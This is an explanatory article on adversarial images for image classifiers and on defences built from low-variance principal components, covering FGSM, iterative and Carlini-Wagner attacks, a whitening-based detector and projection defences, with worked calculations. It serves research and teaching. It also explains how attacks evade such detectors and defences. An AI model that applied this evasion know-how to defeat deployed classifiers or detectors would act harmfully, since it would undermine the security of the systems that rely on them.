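# Detecting and defending against adversarial images through low-variance principal components

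## Adversarial images, principal components and whitening

An adversarial image is an image that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known example, in which a neural network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda but, after researchers added a faint pattern of noise, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The two photographs look alike to a person. Since Szegedy and others described the effect in neural networks in a 2014 paper, researchers have tried to train classifiers that resist such images and to build detectors that catch them.

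Some of these attempts rely on principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions in a dataset by how much the data vary along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that adversarial images have unusual energy along the directions where natural images barely vary. Other researchers proposed removing those directions before classification. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then got past both the detector and the defence with attacks that leave those directions unchanged.

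### Distortion and the standard attacks

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, x, which is a point in a space with one dimension per value. It assigns the image a label, C(x). An adversarial image x′ is a point close to x that the classifier labels differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a specific wrong label, t, that the attacker chose in advance.

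We measure how close x′ is to x by the distortion, which is the size of the change x′ − x. Unless a paper names another norm, this means the Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white gives an L2 distortion of 1, and so does changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each. The L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, distinguishes the two cases (1 against 0.1), and so does the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels (1 against 100). None of these norms perfectly matches what a person notices, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

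The experiments repeatedly use three image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of sled dog.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

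x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, which training minimizes, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises for each pixel. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same amount ε. The attack requires one backward pass through the network.

Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the success of the fast gradient sign method to the way small changes add up across many pixels. If a unit in the network multiplies n pixel values by weights whose average size is m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's output by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, they raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9%, and with ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, they raised a convolutional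 network's error rate to 87.15%. These changes are not small by the L2 measure, since moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a distortion of 0.25 × √784 = 7.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applies the one-step method repeatedly. Each iteration computes the gradient, takes a small step of size α in the direction of its sign, and clips the result so that every pixel stays within ε of its original value and within the valid range. The experiments used α = 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, the iterative method made finer changes than the one-step method and fooled the classifier more often at moderate values of ε.

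Both gradient-sign methods fix the size of the change in advance and leave the label to chance. The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually shortened to the C&W attack, fixes the label and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In its L2 form it uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared distortion. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i (the "logit", before conversion to a probability), so the difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for the target t. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant κ sets how far the target's score can rise above the others before the second term stops decreasing. With κ = 0, the target's score ends up only just the highest, while a larger κ produces what Carlini and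 Wagner call a high-confidence adversarial image.

The weight c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same, and if c is too large, the distance term has almost no effect. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by binary search. They keep the pixels valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w instead. They use logits because probabilities barely respond to small changes near a clean image but respond very steeply close to the boundary, so no single c suits the whole search.

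The attack is slow but makes small changes to the image. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean distortion of 2.05 against an undefended MNIST network and 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

### Principal components

PCA starts from a set of n training images. Subtract the average image from each, so that the data are centred on zero, and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

whose entries record how each pair of pixels varies together. As *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) sets out, this matrix always has a symmetric factorisation, C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions in pixel space, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. They are the eigenvectors of C, and they are the principal components. Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, by convention in order from largest to smallest, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the data along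 component uⱼ. (Strictly, both come from a sample and are estimates of the true ones, a point that *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) makes explicit.) One can picture the data as a cloud in the shape of an ellipsoid. The first component is its longest axis, and the last components are the axes along which the cloud is nearly flat.

An MNIST image has 784 components and a CIFAR-10 image 3,072, one for each pixel value. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the high-variance components are mostly broad patches of light and dark, while the low-variance ones are fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. Papers call low-variance components "later", "last" or "low-ranked"; Carlini and Wagner call them "larger", meaning larger in index.

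For a centred image x, the vector Uᵀx lists its coefficients, which measure how much of each component the image contains. Multiplying by Uᵀ only rotates the axes, so it loses no information and preserves length. The squared L2 distortion of an attack therefore equals the sum of its squared changes to the coefficients. Changing a coefficient by 0.05 adds the same amount to the squared distortion whether its component has the most variance or the least.

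### Whitening

Measured against the natural spread of the data, those two changes are very different, and whitening makes the difference visible. It divides each coefficient by the standard deviation of the data along that component:

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀx

After this step every coefficient has variance 1 across the training data, and no two are correlated.

Suppose data have just two components, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.01, and an attacker adds 0.05 along each. The L2 distortion is about 0.07, and both components contribute equally to it. Whitening divides each change by its component's standard deviation, so these equal changes become 0.005 along the wide component and 5 along the narrow one. Whitened coefficients of natural images have a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 0.005 is negligible compared with their normal variation, while a shift of 5 moves the image five standard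 deviations.

The formula above is PCA whitening, and it is one of infinitely many options, because whitened data stay white under any further rotation. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare five. One of them, ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase components analysis"), takes the PCA-whitened vector and rotates it back to pixels:

UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀx

ZCA whitening produces an image again, and Kessy and colleagues prove that this image has the smallest average squared distance from the original data of all whitened versions. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) points out that a person can still recognise what a ZCA-whitened image shows, but not what a PCA-whitened one shows. So PCA whitening suits a detector that needs to examine coefficients one by one, while ZCA whitening is better for figures that people will look at.

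When an eigenvalue is close to zero, whitening divides by a number close to zero, which amplifies rounding errors along with everything else. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue before taking the square root, but this can also greatly reduce the whitened coefficients of low-variance components. In the two-component example, adding 0.01 to both eigenvalues leaves the whitened coefficient of 0.005 almost unchanged but reduces the other from 5 to about 0.5.

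### Scoring a detector, and what the attacker knows

A detector gives each image a score and flags those above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

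AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate will raise about fifty false alarms per thousand images and catch at most one attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and recall is another name for the true positive rate.

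Any such score also depends on who made the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know that a detector is in place.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of defence is in use and how the defender trained it, without having its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on other data, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of images that fool one network to fool another.
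- A perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

The zero-knowledge attack is the easiest to withstand, and a detector that misses it has no chance against the others. An attack is adaptive if it is designed against a known defence, so the zero-knowledge attack is non-adaptive. Many papers call the perfect-knowledge case "white-box".

### The low-variance account

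A linear classifier shows most plainly why low-variance components can be related to a classifier's mistakes, because the smallest change to an image that alters its decision has an exact formula. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) give the size of this change as the gap between two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The change points along that difference.

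Let a and b be an image's coefficients on the two earlier components, which have standard deviations of 10 and 0.01, and suppose the correct label depends only on whether a is positive. A classifier that uses the score a alone is as robust as possible, and an image with a = 10 and b = 0 must change by 10 before its predicted label flips. If the classifier uses a + 100b instead, the extra term has a standard deviation of only 1 for natural images, against 10 for a, so only about 3 in 100 predicted labels change (assuming both coefficients follow independent normal distributions). But the smallest change that flips the same image's label is now 10 divided by √(1 + 100²), or about 0.1, and nearly all of it is in b.

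*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that any classification boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance with little or no loss of accuracy, and that the tilt can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since it rewards accuracy on natural images. Bhagoji and colleagues make much the same point, saying that a network could learn linear transformations that would help against attackers, but standard training does not lead to them because it does not optimise for robustness.

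For deep networks the tilt is a hypothesis, though some papers state it as fact. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) attributes adversarial images to a boundary tilted along low-variance directions and conjectures that adversarial training (training on adversarial images with their correct labels) removes the tilt. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still lists the tilt as a possible explanation, along with Goodfellow's explanation from linearity and a third view that networks behave well near the manifold, the curved surface where natural data lie, but become brittle as soon as an image leaves it.

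What people call the low-variance explanation runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The trace claim is that ordinary attacks, made without regard to any defence, leave a measurable excess in the low-variance components of images, as Hendrycks and Gimpel reported. Whatever its cause, this excess would be enough for a detector to work against a zero-knowledge attacker.

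The sensitivity claim is that classifiers respond far more strongly to changes along low-variance components than the usefulness of those components warrants. The weight of 100 on b is an example, and Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is the general case.

The necessity claim is that attacks depend on the last principal components, so an attacker who cannot use them must make much larger changes. Defences that remove these components before classification work only if this is true. Carlini and Wagner note that, if it is, restricting an attack to the first components should sharply increase the distortion it requires. In the two-component example, the required distortion rises from 0.1 to 10.

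## Detecting adversarial images by the variance of their whitened coefficients

The first evidence for the trace claim was visual. In *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*, the first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made adversarial images against a 32-layer residual network. A person could hardly tell these images from clean ones, but whitening them made the difference obvious. They added that neural networks may roughly whiten their inputs, as some researchers think the human eye does, so a whitened image might show better than the original what a network responds to.

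That last suggestion is about how classifiers work, and comparing pictures side by side cannot test it. In the final version of the paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel turned the visible difference into a number and used that number to build a detector that doesn't use the classifier.

### From an image to a score

The detector needs only a set of clean training images. It works in four steps:

1. Run PCA on the training images to obtain the average image, the principal components U and their variances Λ.
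2. Subtract the average from the image under test and whiten the result, z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀx. The entries of z run from the highest-variance component to the lowest.
3. Keep only the whitened tail. It starts at entry 10,000 on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels), at entry 2,500 on CIFAR-10 and at entry 700 on MNIST.
4. Compute the variance among the entries of the tail, and flag the image if this variance exceeds a threshold.

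If the tail has m entries and their average is z̄, the score is

v = (1/m) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

Whitening sets the variance of each coefficient across many images to 1, while the score is the variance among the coefficients of a single image. The score averages close to 1 over the training images, but a single clean image can score well above or below that. A blurred photograph contains little fine detail and should score low, while a sharp photograph of grass or gravel should score high. An adversarial image made from the blurred photograph could therefore score lower than the clean photograph of grass, in which case no threshold would classify both correctly.

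Subtracting z̄ makes little difference because z̄ stays near zero. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since u and −u describe the same axis, so positive and negative entries tend to cancel. In practice, the score is the average squared entry of the tail, which is the tail's energy divided by m.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on images from FGSM and an iterative attack, neither of which was designed to evade it. They tested evasion separately, using an attack with a log-barrier penalty.

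| Dataset | Components in total | Entries in the tail | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 2,289 | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 573 | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 784 | 85 | 100% | 100% |

The first version of the paper describes an iterative attack of this kind in detail. It picks a wrong label t at random and uses gradient descent to minimise

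L(x′, t) + β‖x′ − x‖²

where L is the network's loss for the label t. The weight β was 10⁻⁴ and the step size 5 × 10⁻³, and the attack stopped as soon as the network's confidence in the wrong label passed 50%. With so small a β, the penalty on distortion does almost nothing. At an L2 distortion of 1 it adds 0.0001 to the total, while the usual cross-entropy loss at 50% confidence is still about 0.69. What kept the changes small was mainly the early stop. The C&W attack, by contrast, searches for the weighting that gives the smallest change.

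In that first version, Hendrycks and Gimpel left out FGSM because iterative attacks make finer changes. By the same reasoning, the last column of the table is a better test of the detector than the 100% results for FGSM, which are easier to achieve.

An AUROC of 92.8% is also less impressive when false alarms must be rare. Carlini and Wagner argue that a practical detector needs a false positive rate well below 1%, and they recommend reporting the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. That number can't be determined from the AUROC alone. But if the scores of clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 92.8% would catch about 40% of adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate.

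### Why whitening magnifies a small change

The detector's sensitivity follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the L2 length of the whole change to an image with d pixel values, and suppose that the change spreads evenly over the d principal components. (In the formula for FGSM, ε stood for the change to each pixel. In this calculation that step is s instead.) The squared change to each coefficient is therefore ε²/d, and whitening divides it by λᵢ. Over the whole tail, then, the change adds

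(ε²/d) Σ 1/λᵢ

to the energy, where the sum runs over the tail's components. A clean image has tail energy of about m on average. Dividing by m, the average score goes from 1 to

1 + (ε²/d) × (the average of 1/λᵢ over the tail)

FGSM changes every pixel by s, so the perturbation has length ε = s√d, and ε²/d = s². A step of s = 0.02 is about five grey levels out of 255, which is hard to see in a photograph. If natural images have a standard deviation of 0.005 along each tail component, the change is four times that size. The squared ratio is 16, so the average score rises from 1 to 17.

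The calculation leaves out twice the product of the clean image's coefficient zᵢ and the change the attack adds to it, a term that appears when their sum is squared. This product averages to zero when the direction of the change is unrelated to the sign of zᵢ. An attack that tended to cancel existing detail would make the product negative and could leave the score unchanged or lower it. A detector that flags only high scores would miss such an image.

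The average of 1/λᵢ also depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalues, so a single component along which the training images hardly vary can largely determine the score. Suppose that 84 of the 85 tail components on MNIST had a variance of 0.01 and the last had a variance of 10⁻¹². The 84 would together contribute 8,400 to the sum, and the last would contribute a trillion.

### Adversarial noise or any noise

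The calculation assumes only that the change has a given length and is spread evenly over the principal components, so it also applies to changes that do not fool a classifier. Random noise meets the second condition better than an adversarial change does. Adding independent random noise of standard deviation s to every pixel also adds noise of standard deviation s along every principal component, because rotating the axes does not alter noise of this kind. An adversarial change may have more or less of its length in the low-variance components than the assumption of an even spread implies.

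We should therefore expect the detector to flag a grainy photograph, even one that every classifier labels correctly. The obvious check is to add random noise of the same length as the adversarial change and compare the scores, but Hendrycks and Gimpel report no such control. They compared adversarial images with clean ones, as did Carlini and Wagner when they re-tested the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel remark that general methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data) may also work on adversarial images. Their own score is probably best understood as such a method.

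Cameras produce more noise in poor light, and sharpening or compressing an image changes its finest patterns. A threshold that works on CIFAR-10 test images, which come from the same collection as the training images, could therefore cause false alarms on photographs from another source.

The missing control also limits what we can infer about why classifiers are vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the tail contains 573 of 3,072 components, or 18.7%, so random noise puts on average 18.7% of its squared length there. If adversarial changes also put 18.7% there, they would not be concentrated in low-variance components, but the detector would still work because whitening magnifies any change in the tail. A share of 50% would be evidence that adversarial changes are concentrated in these components, which would be relevant to the sensitivity claim. AUROC cannot distinguish the two cases, so the results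 in the table support the trace claim for the two attacks but are not evidence for or against the sensitivity claim.

### The blank borders of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with a stronger attack and a different measurement. They ran PCA on the MNIST training images and gave each component j the score

S(j) = (1/N) Σ |PCA(Xᵢ)ⱼ|

which is the size of the coefficient on that component, ignoring its sign, averaged over N images. They then used the C&W attack to find the nearest adversarial example for each test image, and computed the same 784 scores for those.

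Natural and adversarial images did not differ in the first components but differed greatly in the later ones. So far this agreed with Hendrycks and Gimpel's results. Carlini and Wagner accepted that on MNIST the detector catches an attacker who is unaware of it, then looked for the cause of the difference. The last 74 components, 9.4% of the total, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. They are concentrated on pixels near the border, which are almost always exactly 0 in a natural MNIST image but usually slightly positive in an adversarial one.

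This number is more damaging given the detector's cut-off. The tail on MNIST runs from entry 700 to entry 784, and the last 74 components are entries 711 to 784. So 74 of the 85 entries the detector examines belong to components with practically no variance. On MNIST, the detector mostly checks whether pixels that were blank in the training images are still blank.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the blank border to how MNIST was built, but they wrongly describe the digits as 24 by 24 images centred on a 28 by 28 grid. According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the digits were scaled to fit a 20 by 20 box, keeping their proportions, and then placed with their centre of mass at the centre of the 28 by 28 field. The correction helps the argument because the smaller box leaves a wider margin, which is four pixels on each side rather than two if the box is exactly centred.

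However, centring by mass makes the margin uneven. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so centring its mass shifts the figure down. Different digits therefore extend into different parts of the margin. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that only 65 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. The outermost ring of the grid has 108 pixels, so some pixels on the edge contain ink in at least one image.

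The 65 blank pixels account for 65 components with zero variance. The other nine of Carlini and Wagner's 74 probably come from pixels that are blank in all 60,000 training images but not in every test image, or that contain ink in very few training images. For example, if two border pixels are non-zero only in the same training image, some weighted difference between them is zero in every training image, which adds another zero-variance direction.

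The number of such directions depends on the preprocessing. LeCun and colleagues mention that the digits were first prepared with a different method, which centred each digit by its bounding box instead of its centre of mass. With the same 20 by 20 box, that method would leave all 384 pixels outside the box blank in every image, and almost half of all components would have zero variance. The detector would then have far more blank pixels to check, even though the digits and the attacks on them would be the same in kind.

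Random noise would trigger this version of the detector, and so would some ordinary images. If someone moved a clean digit a few pixels towards a corner, its ink would fall on pixels that are blank in the training set, and the score would be enormous even if the classifier still labelled the digit correctly.

Attacks alter pixels that carry no information because training doesn't teach the network to ignore them. In a fully connected first layer, the training signal for a weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If the pixel is always 0, the data never move the weight from its random starting value. The trained network then responds to the pixel more or less arbitrarily, and an attack that follows the gradient uses that response. An attack that keeps pixel values valid can only brighten a pixel that starts at 0, which fits the slightly positive values that Carlini and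 Wagner saw. This is a small but real example of the sensitivity claim, since the network responds to something that was useless in training.

The C&W attack may add its own trace because its tanh formula for pixel values never gives exactly 0. A blank pixel can therefore end up very slightly above 0 even if changing it has no effect on the label. Carlini and Wagner do not discuss this possibility, and the effect may be negligible beside the changes the attack makes to alter the label. But almost any change is large relative to the natural spread in components with almost no variance.

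### Ten billion standard deviations

For FGSM on MNIST, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported a gap of 10 billion standard deviations between adversarial and clean images. The gap is this large because of MNIST's blank pixels.

A pixel with values between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the total variance of all 784 MNIST pixels is at most 196. The last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of that total, so their combined variance is less than 2 × 10⁻²⁸, and the standard deviation along any one of them is below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If an attack changes one of these coefficients by 0.1, the whitened coefficient changes by more than seven trillion.

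The exact figure has little meaning. A pixel that is blank in every image has a true variance of zero, so when software computes 10⁻³⁰ instead, whitening divides by the square root of a rounding error. Another program, or the same one at a different numerical precision, could give a gap a thousand times larger or smaller for the same images.

Researchers who use MNIST for other purposes know the problem and work around it. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that, because the edge pixels are uniform, methods that invert the covariance matrix, as whitening in effect does, cannot be used directly. *Fast Swap-Based Element Selection for Multiplication-Free Dimension Reduction* (2026) adds 10⁻⁵ times the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue, so that every component is treated as having a standard deviation of at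 least about 1/316 of the largest. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) adds random noise to every pixel, because the outer ones do not vary, and then adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue before whitening.

Hendrycks and Gimpel do not report adding a constant to the eigenvalues before whitening. With 0.01 added to each, whitening could multiply a coefficient by at most 10, and a change of 0.25 would become 2.5 instead of many trillions. The detector would probably still separate the images perfectly, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Clean images are exactly zero on the blank pixels, so an image with any change there scores higher. The 100% on MNIST and the 10 billion standard deviations both come from changes to the blank pixels, but only the second depends on dividing by a number close to zero.

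### The conflict over CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, so they are a better test of whether adversarial images leave a trace in general. When Carlini and Wagner repeated their measurement on CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. They concluded that the defence is specific to MNIST. In the slides for a talk on the paper, they said more generally that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

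Yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 92.8% on CIFAR-10 with their iterative attack and 100% with FGSM. A blank border cannot explain either figure. Carlini and Wagner do not address the discrepancy. They also give no number for their own CIFAR-10 comparison, so readers cannot tell how small a difference had to be for them to call it undetectable. The two experiments differed in several ways.

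Carlini and Wagner used only the C&W attack for this comparison, so their result does not contradict the 100% for FGSM on CIFAR-10. They would give that figure little weight, since they consider FGSM easy to detect and advise against relying on it. They also tested a detector that Metzen and others designed to use the activations of a network's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate was 99% for simple attacks such as FGSM, but against the C&W attack it was 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

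The attacks also differed in distortion. In another experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an L2 distortion of 0.43 for an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 with the same step size. Carlini and Wagner report a mean of 0.169 for their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Assuming that both used pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, these distortions are about two grey levels per pixel and about three quarters of one, respectively. The energy that a change adds to the tail grows with the square of its L2 distortion, so if both attacks spread their changes over the components in the same way, the iterative attack adds about 6.5 times as much.

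A difference in confidence is a less likely explanation. The nearest adversarial image only just crosses the boundary, so its wrong label can have a probability of at most about 50%. If the iterative attack kept the stopping rule from the paper's first version, it also stopped soon after the wrong label's probability passed 50%. Its last step could have overshot, but the two sets of images may still have had similar confidence.

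The statistics differed more, because S(j) averages one component over many images, while the detector's score combines 573 components of a single image. A small excess in each component can be almost invisible in a plot of S(j) and still add up to a useful score. Whitening does not explain the difference, since dividing by a component's standard deviation rescales the natural and adversarial values of S(j) equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Carlini and Wagner also describe taking their natural scores from training images and their adversarial scores from altered test images. Comparing each test image with its own altered copy would have made small changes easier to see.

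A rough model shows how distortion and choice of statistic could together reconcile the results. If the 573 whitened tail entries of a clean image are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and an attack raises each variance by 13%, the detector's AUROC would be about 93%, close to what Hendrycks and Gimpel measured, while S(j) would rise by only 6%. Dividing the added energy by 6.5, to match the smaller distortion of the C&W attack, lowers the AUROC to about 59%, not far above guessing. S(j) then rises by only 1%, which someone looking at a plot would probably report as no difference.

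This is an inference from an oversimplified model. Photographs differ in graininess far more than independent normal entries would allow, so the excess that produced the 92.8% was probably larger than 13%. A larger excess should also have been easier for Carlini and Wagner to see. The C&W attack may put a smaller share of its change into the tail than the iterative attack does, which would have the same effect as a smaller distortion. Neither paper reports the experiment that would show which explanation is right, which is to score C&W images with the detector's own statistic at several levels of distortion and compare them with random noise of matching length.

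Another of Carlini and Wagner's tests supports their null result only weakly. They compared natural images with C&W adversarial images using maximum mean discrepancy, a general statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test found no difference on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images in a set. But it also found none on MNIST with sets of 100 images, where the border pixels certainly differ, so it can miss a real difference.

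The measurements therefore don't justify a conclusion as strong as "specific to MNIST". On CIFAR-10, FGSM and a fairly coarse iterative attack left a measurable excess, but Carlini and Wagner could find none for the smallest changes that fool the network. They did not re-test the 92.4% result on Tiny-ImageNet. If the excess shrinks with the square of the distortion, as the calculation implies, the detector responds mainly to how much an attack changes an image, and better attacks make smaller changes.

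## Removing or shrinking low-variance components before classification

A defence can delete the low-variance components from every image and classify what is left, without first having to detect which images are adversarial. If the attacker's changes lie mostly in the deleted components, this removes most of the attack.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proposed this projection defence in *Dimensionality Reduction as a Defense against Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Classifiers* (2017). The later version, *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, written with Sitawarin, extends the idea to other linear transformations and tests it against stronger attacks.

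### How the defence works

The defence has three steps:

1. Compute a matrix B from the training images.
2. Multiply every training image by B and train a classifier on the results.
3. Multiply every new input by the same B before classifying it.

The projection defence sets B = Uₖᵀ, where the columns of Uₖ are the top k principal components. With k = 40, the classifier receives a 784-pixel MNIST image as 40 coefficients. Retraining fits new weights to these coefficients, because the old weights were learned when the discarded components were still present.

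The alternative is B = UₖUₖᵀ, which turns the k coefficients back into an image of the original size. A convolutional network needs this version because its filters work on neighbouring pixels, and the coefficients have no spatial arrangement. For a linear support vector machine (SVM) with the usual penalty on its weights, both versions produce the same classifier, but using the k coefficients directly is faster.

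The method requires little computation. Finding the components of n images with d pixels takes on the order of d²n + d³ operations and is done only once. Projecting each new image onto the first k components then takes about dk multiplications, or roughly 31,000 for MNIST at k = 40. Training is also faster because the inputs are smaller.

### Why low-variance components need large weights

A linear classifier computes a score wᵀx + b. Its weight on principal component i is ŵᵢ, the i-th entry of Uᵀw. The coefficient of component i has a standard deviation of √λᵢ across natural images, so its contribution to the score has a standard deviation of |ŵᵢ|√λᵢ. Two components therefore influence the score equally only if their weights are proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a component with a hundredth of the standard deviation needs a hundred times the weight.

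Large weights help the attacker, since the smallest successful change points along w.

Suppose two components have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 100. An image with coefficients (1, 0.01) gets a score of 1 + 1 = 2. The smallest change that brings this score to zero has length 2/√(1² + 100²), or about 0.02. If we delete the second component, the score falls to 1, but an attacker now needs a change of length 1 to bring it to zero, about fifty times as large as before.

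Deleting the second component will cause some images to be misclassified. For example, if the correct label is positive and the coefficients are (−0.5, 0.008), the full classifier gives a score of 0.3, which is correct, but without the second component the score is −0.5 and the label is wrong.

To check the argument, Bhagoji and colleagues trained an SVM on MNIST and plotted the size of each weight |ŵᵢ| against √λᵢ. As predicted, the weights tended to rise as √λᵢ fell. One clear exception was the first component, which has both the highest variance and the largest weight. They explain that it is by far the most useful component for classification. The 1/√λᵢ argument gives the weight a component needs for a given amount of influence, and a very useful component can have much more influence than the rest.

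The trend should also fail at the other extreme, where components have zero variance. If the training images never vary along a direction, a weight on that direction would add to the SVM's penalty without improving any prediction, so training sets it to zero. An SVM therefore gives no weight to pixels that are blank in every MNIST training image, unlike a neural network. If low-variance components make an SVM vulnerable, those components must have small but nonzero variance.

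The defence also assumes that patterns in high-variance components are more likely to hold for new images. PCA does not guarantee this, because it does not use the labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies linear classifiers trained on a network's features and makes the opposite assumption, that the features with large eigenvalues are spurious. Spurious features accompany a label without defining it. Whitening removed the classifier's bias towards these features and, on some benchmarks, improved accuracy for the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

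The right assumption depends on the data. Bhagoji and colleagues have good reason for theirs on MNIST, where the digits are centred and similar in size. Their SVM lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when they kept only 80 of the 784 components.

### What a linear map does to an SVM's penalty

Projection keeps a component whole or deletes it. To see what gentler maps do, suppose that B is square and invertible, and train an SVM with weights v on the transformed images Bx. Its score is

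vᵀBx + b = (Bᵀv)ᵀx + b

So the whole system, map and SVM together, is a linear classifier of the original image with weights w = Bᵀv.

SVM training balances errors on the training images against the penalty ‖v‖². Since v = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w, the penalty in terms of w is

‖v‖² = wᵀB⁻¹(Bᵀ)⁻¹w = wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w

The transposes in the published derivation are inconsistent, but the derivation requires this result. Without the map, the penalty would be ‖w‖², which penalizes weights equally in all directions. With the map, the penalty is larger for weights in directions that B shrinks and smaller in directions that B stretches.

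Projection onto the top k components is the limiting case of shrinking the others. As B shrinks a component towards zero, the penalty on any nonzero weight for that component grows without bound, and at zero the classifier cannot use it. The penalty on weights for the top k components stays the same.

### Anti-whitening and its reverse

Anti-whitening makes this change gradual. It uses the map

B = Λ^(c/2)Uᵀ

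which multiplies the coefficient of component i by λᵢ^(c/2). With c = 2, each coefficient is multiplied by its own variance, so components that already vary little shrink much further. Since BᵀB = UΛᶜUᵀ = Cᶜ, where C is the covariance matrix of the data, the penalty becomes

wᵀC⁻ᶜw = Σ ŵᵢ²/λᵢᶜ

At c = 0 the map only rotates the axes, and the penalty is the ordinary one. At c = −1 the map is the whitening that Hendrycks and Gimpel used in their detector. In the two-component example, with variances of 1 and 0.0001 and weights of 1 and 100, the penalties are:

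| Map | Penalty on the first weight | Penalty on the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening (c = −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation only (c = 0) | 1 | 10,000 |
| Anti-whitening, c = 1 | 1 | 100,000,000 |
| Anti-whitening, c = 2 | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Anti-whitening puts an extremely large penalty on the vulnerable classifier from the example, so training will produce it only if the second component prevents a great many errors. Whitening makes the penalty small, because at c = −1 it equals wᵀCw, the variance of the classifier's score over the training images, and a large weight on a low-variance component adds little to it.

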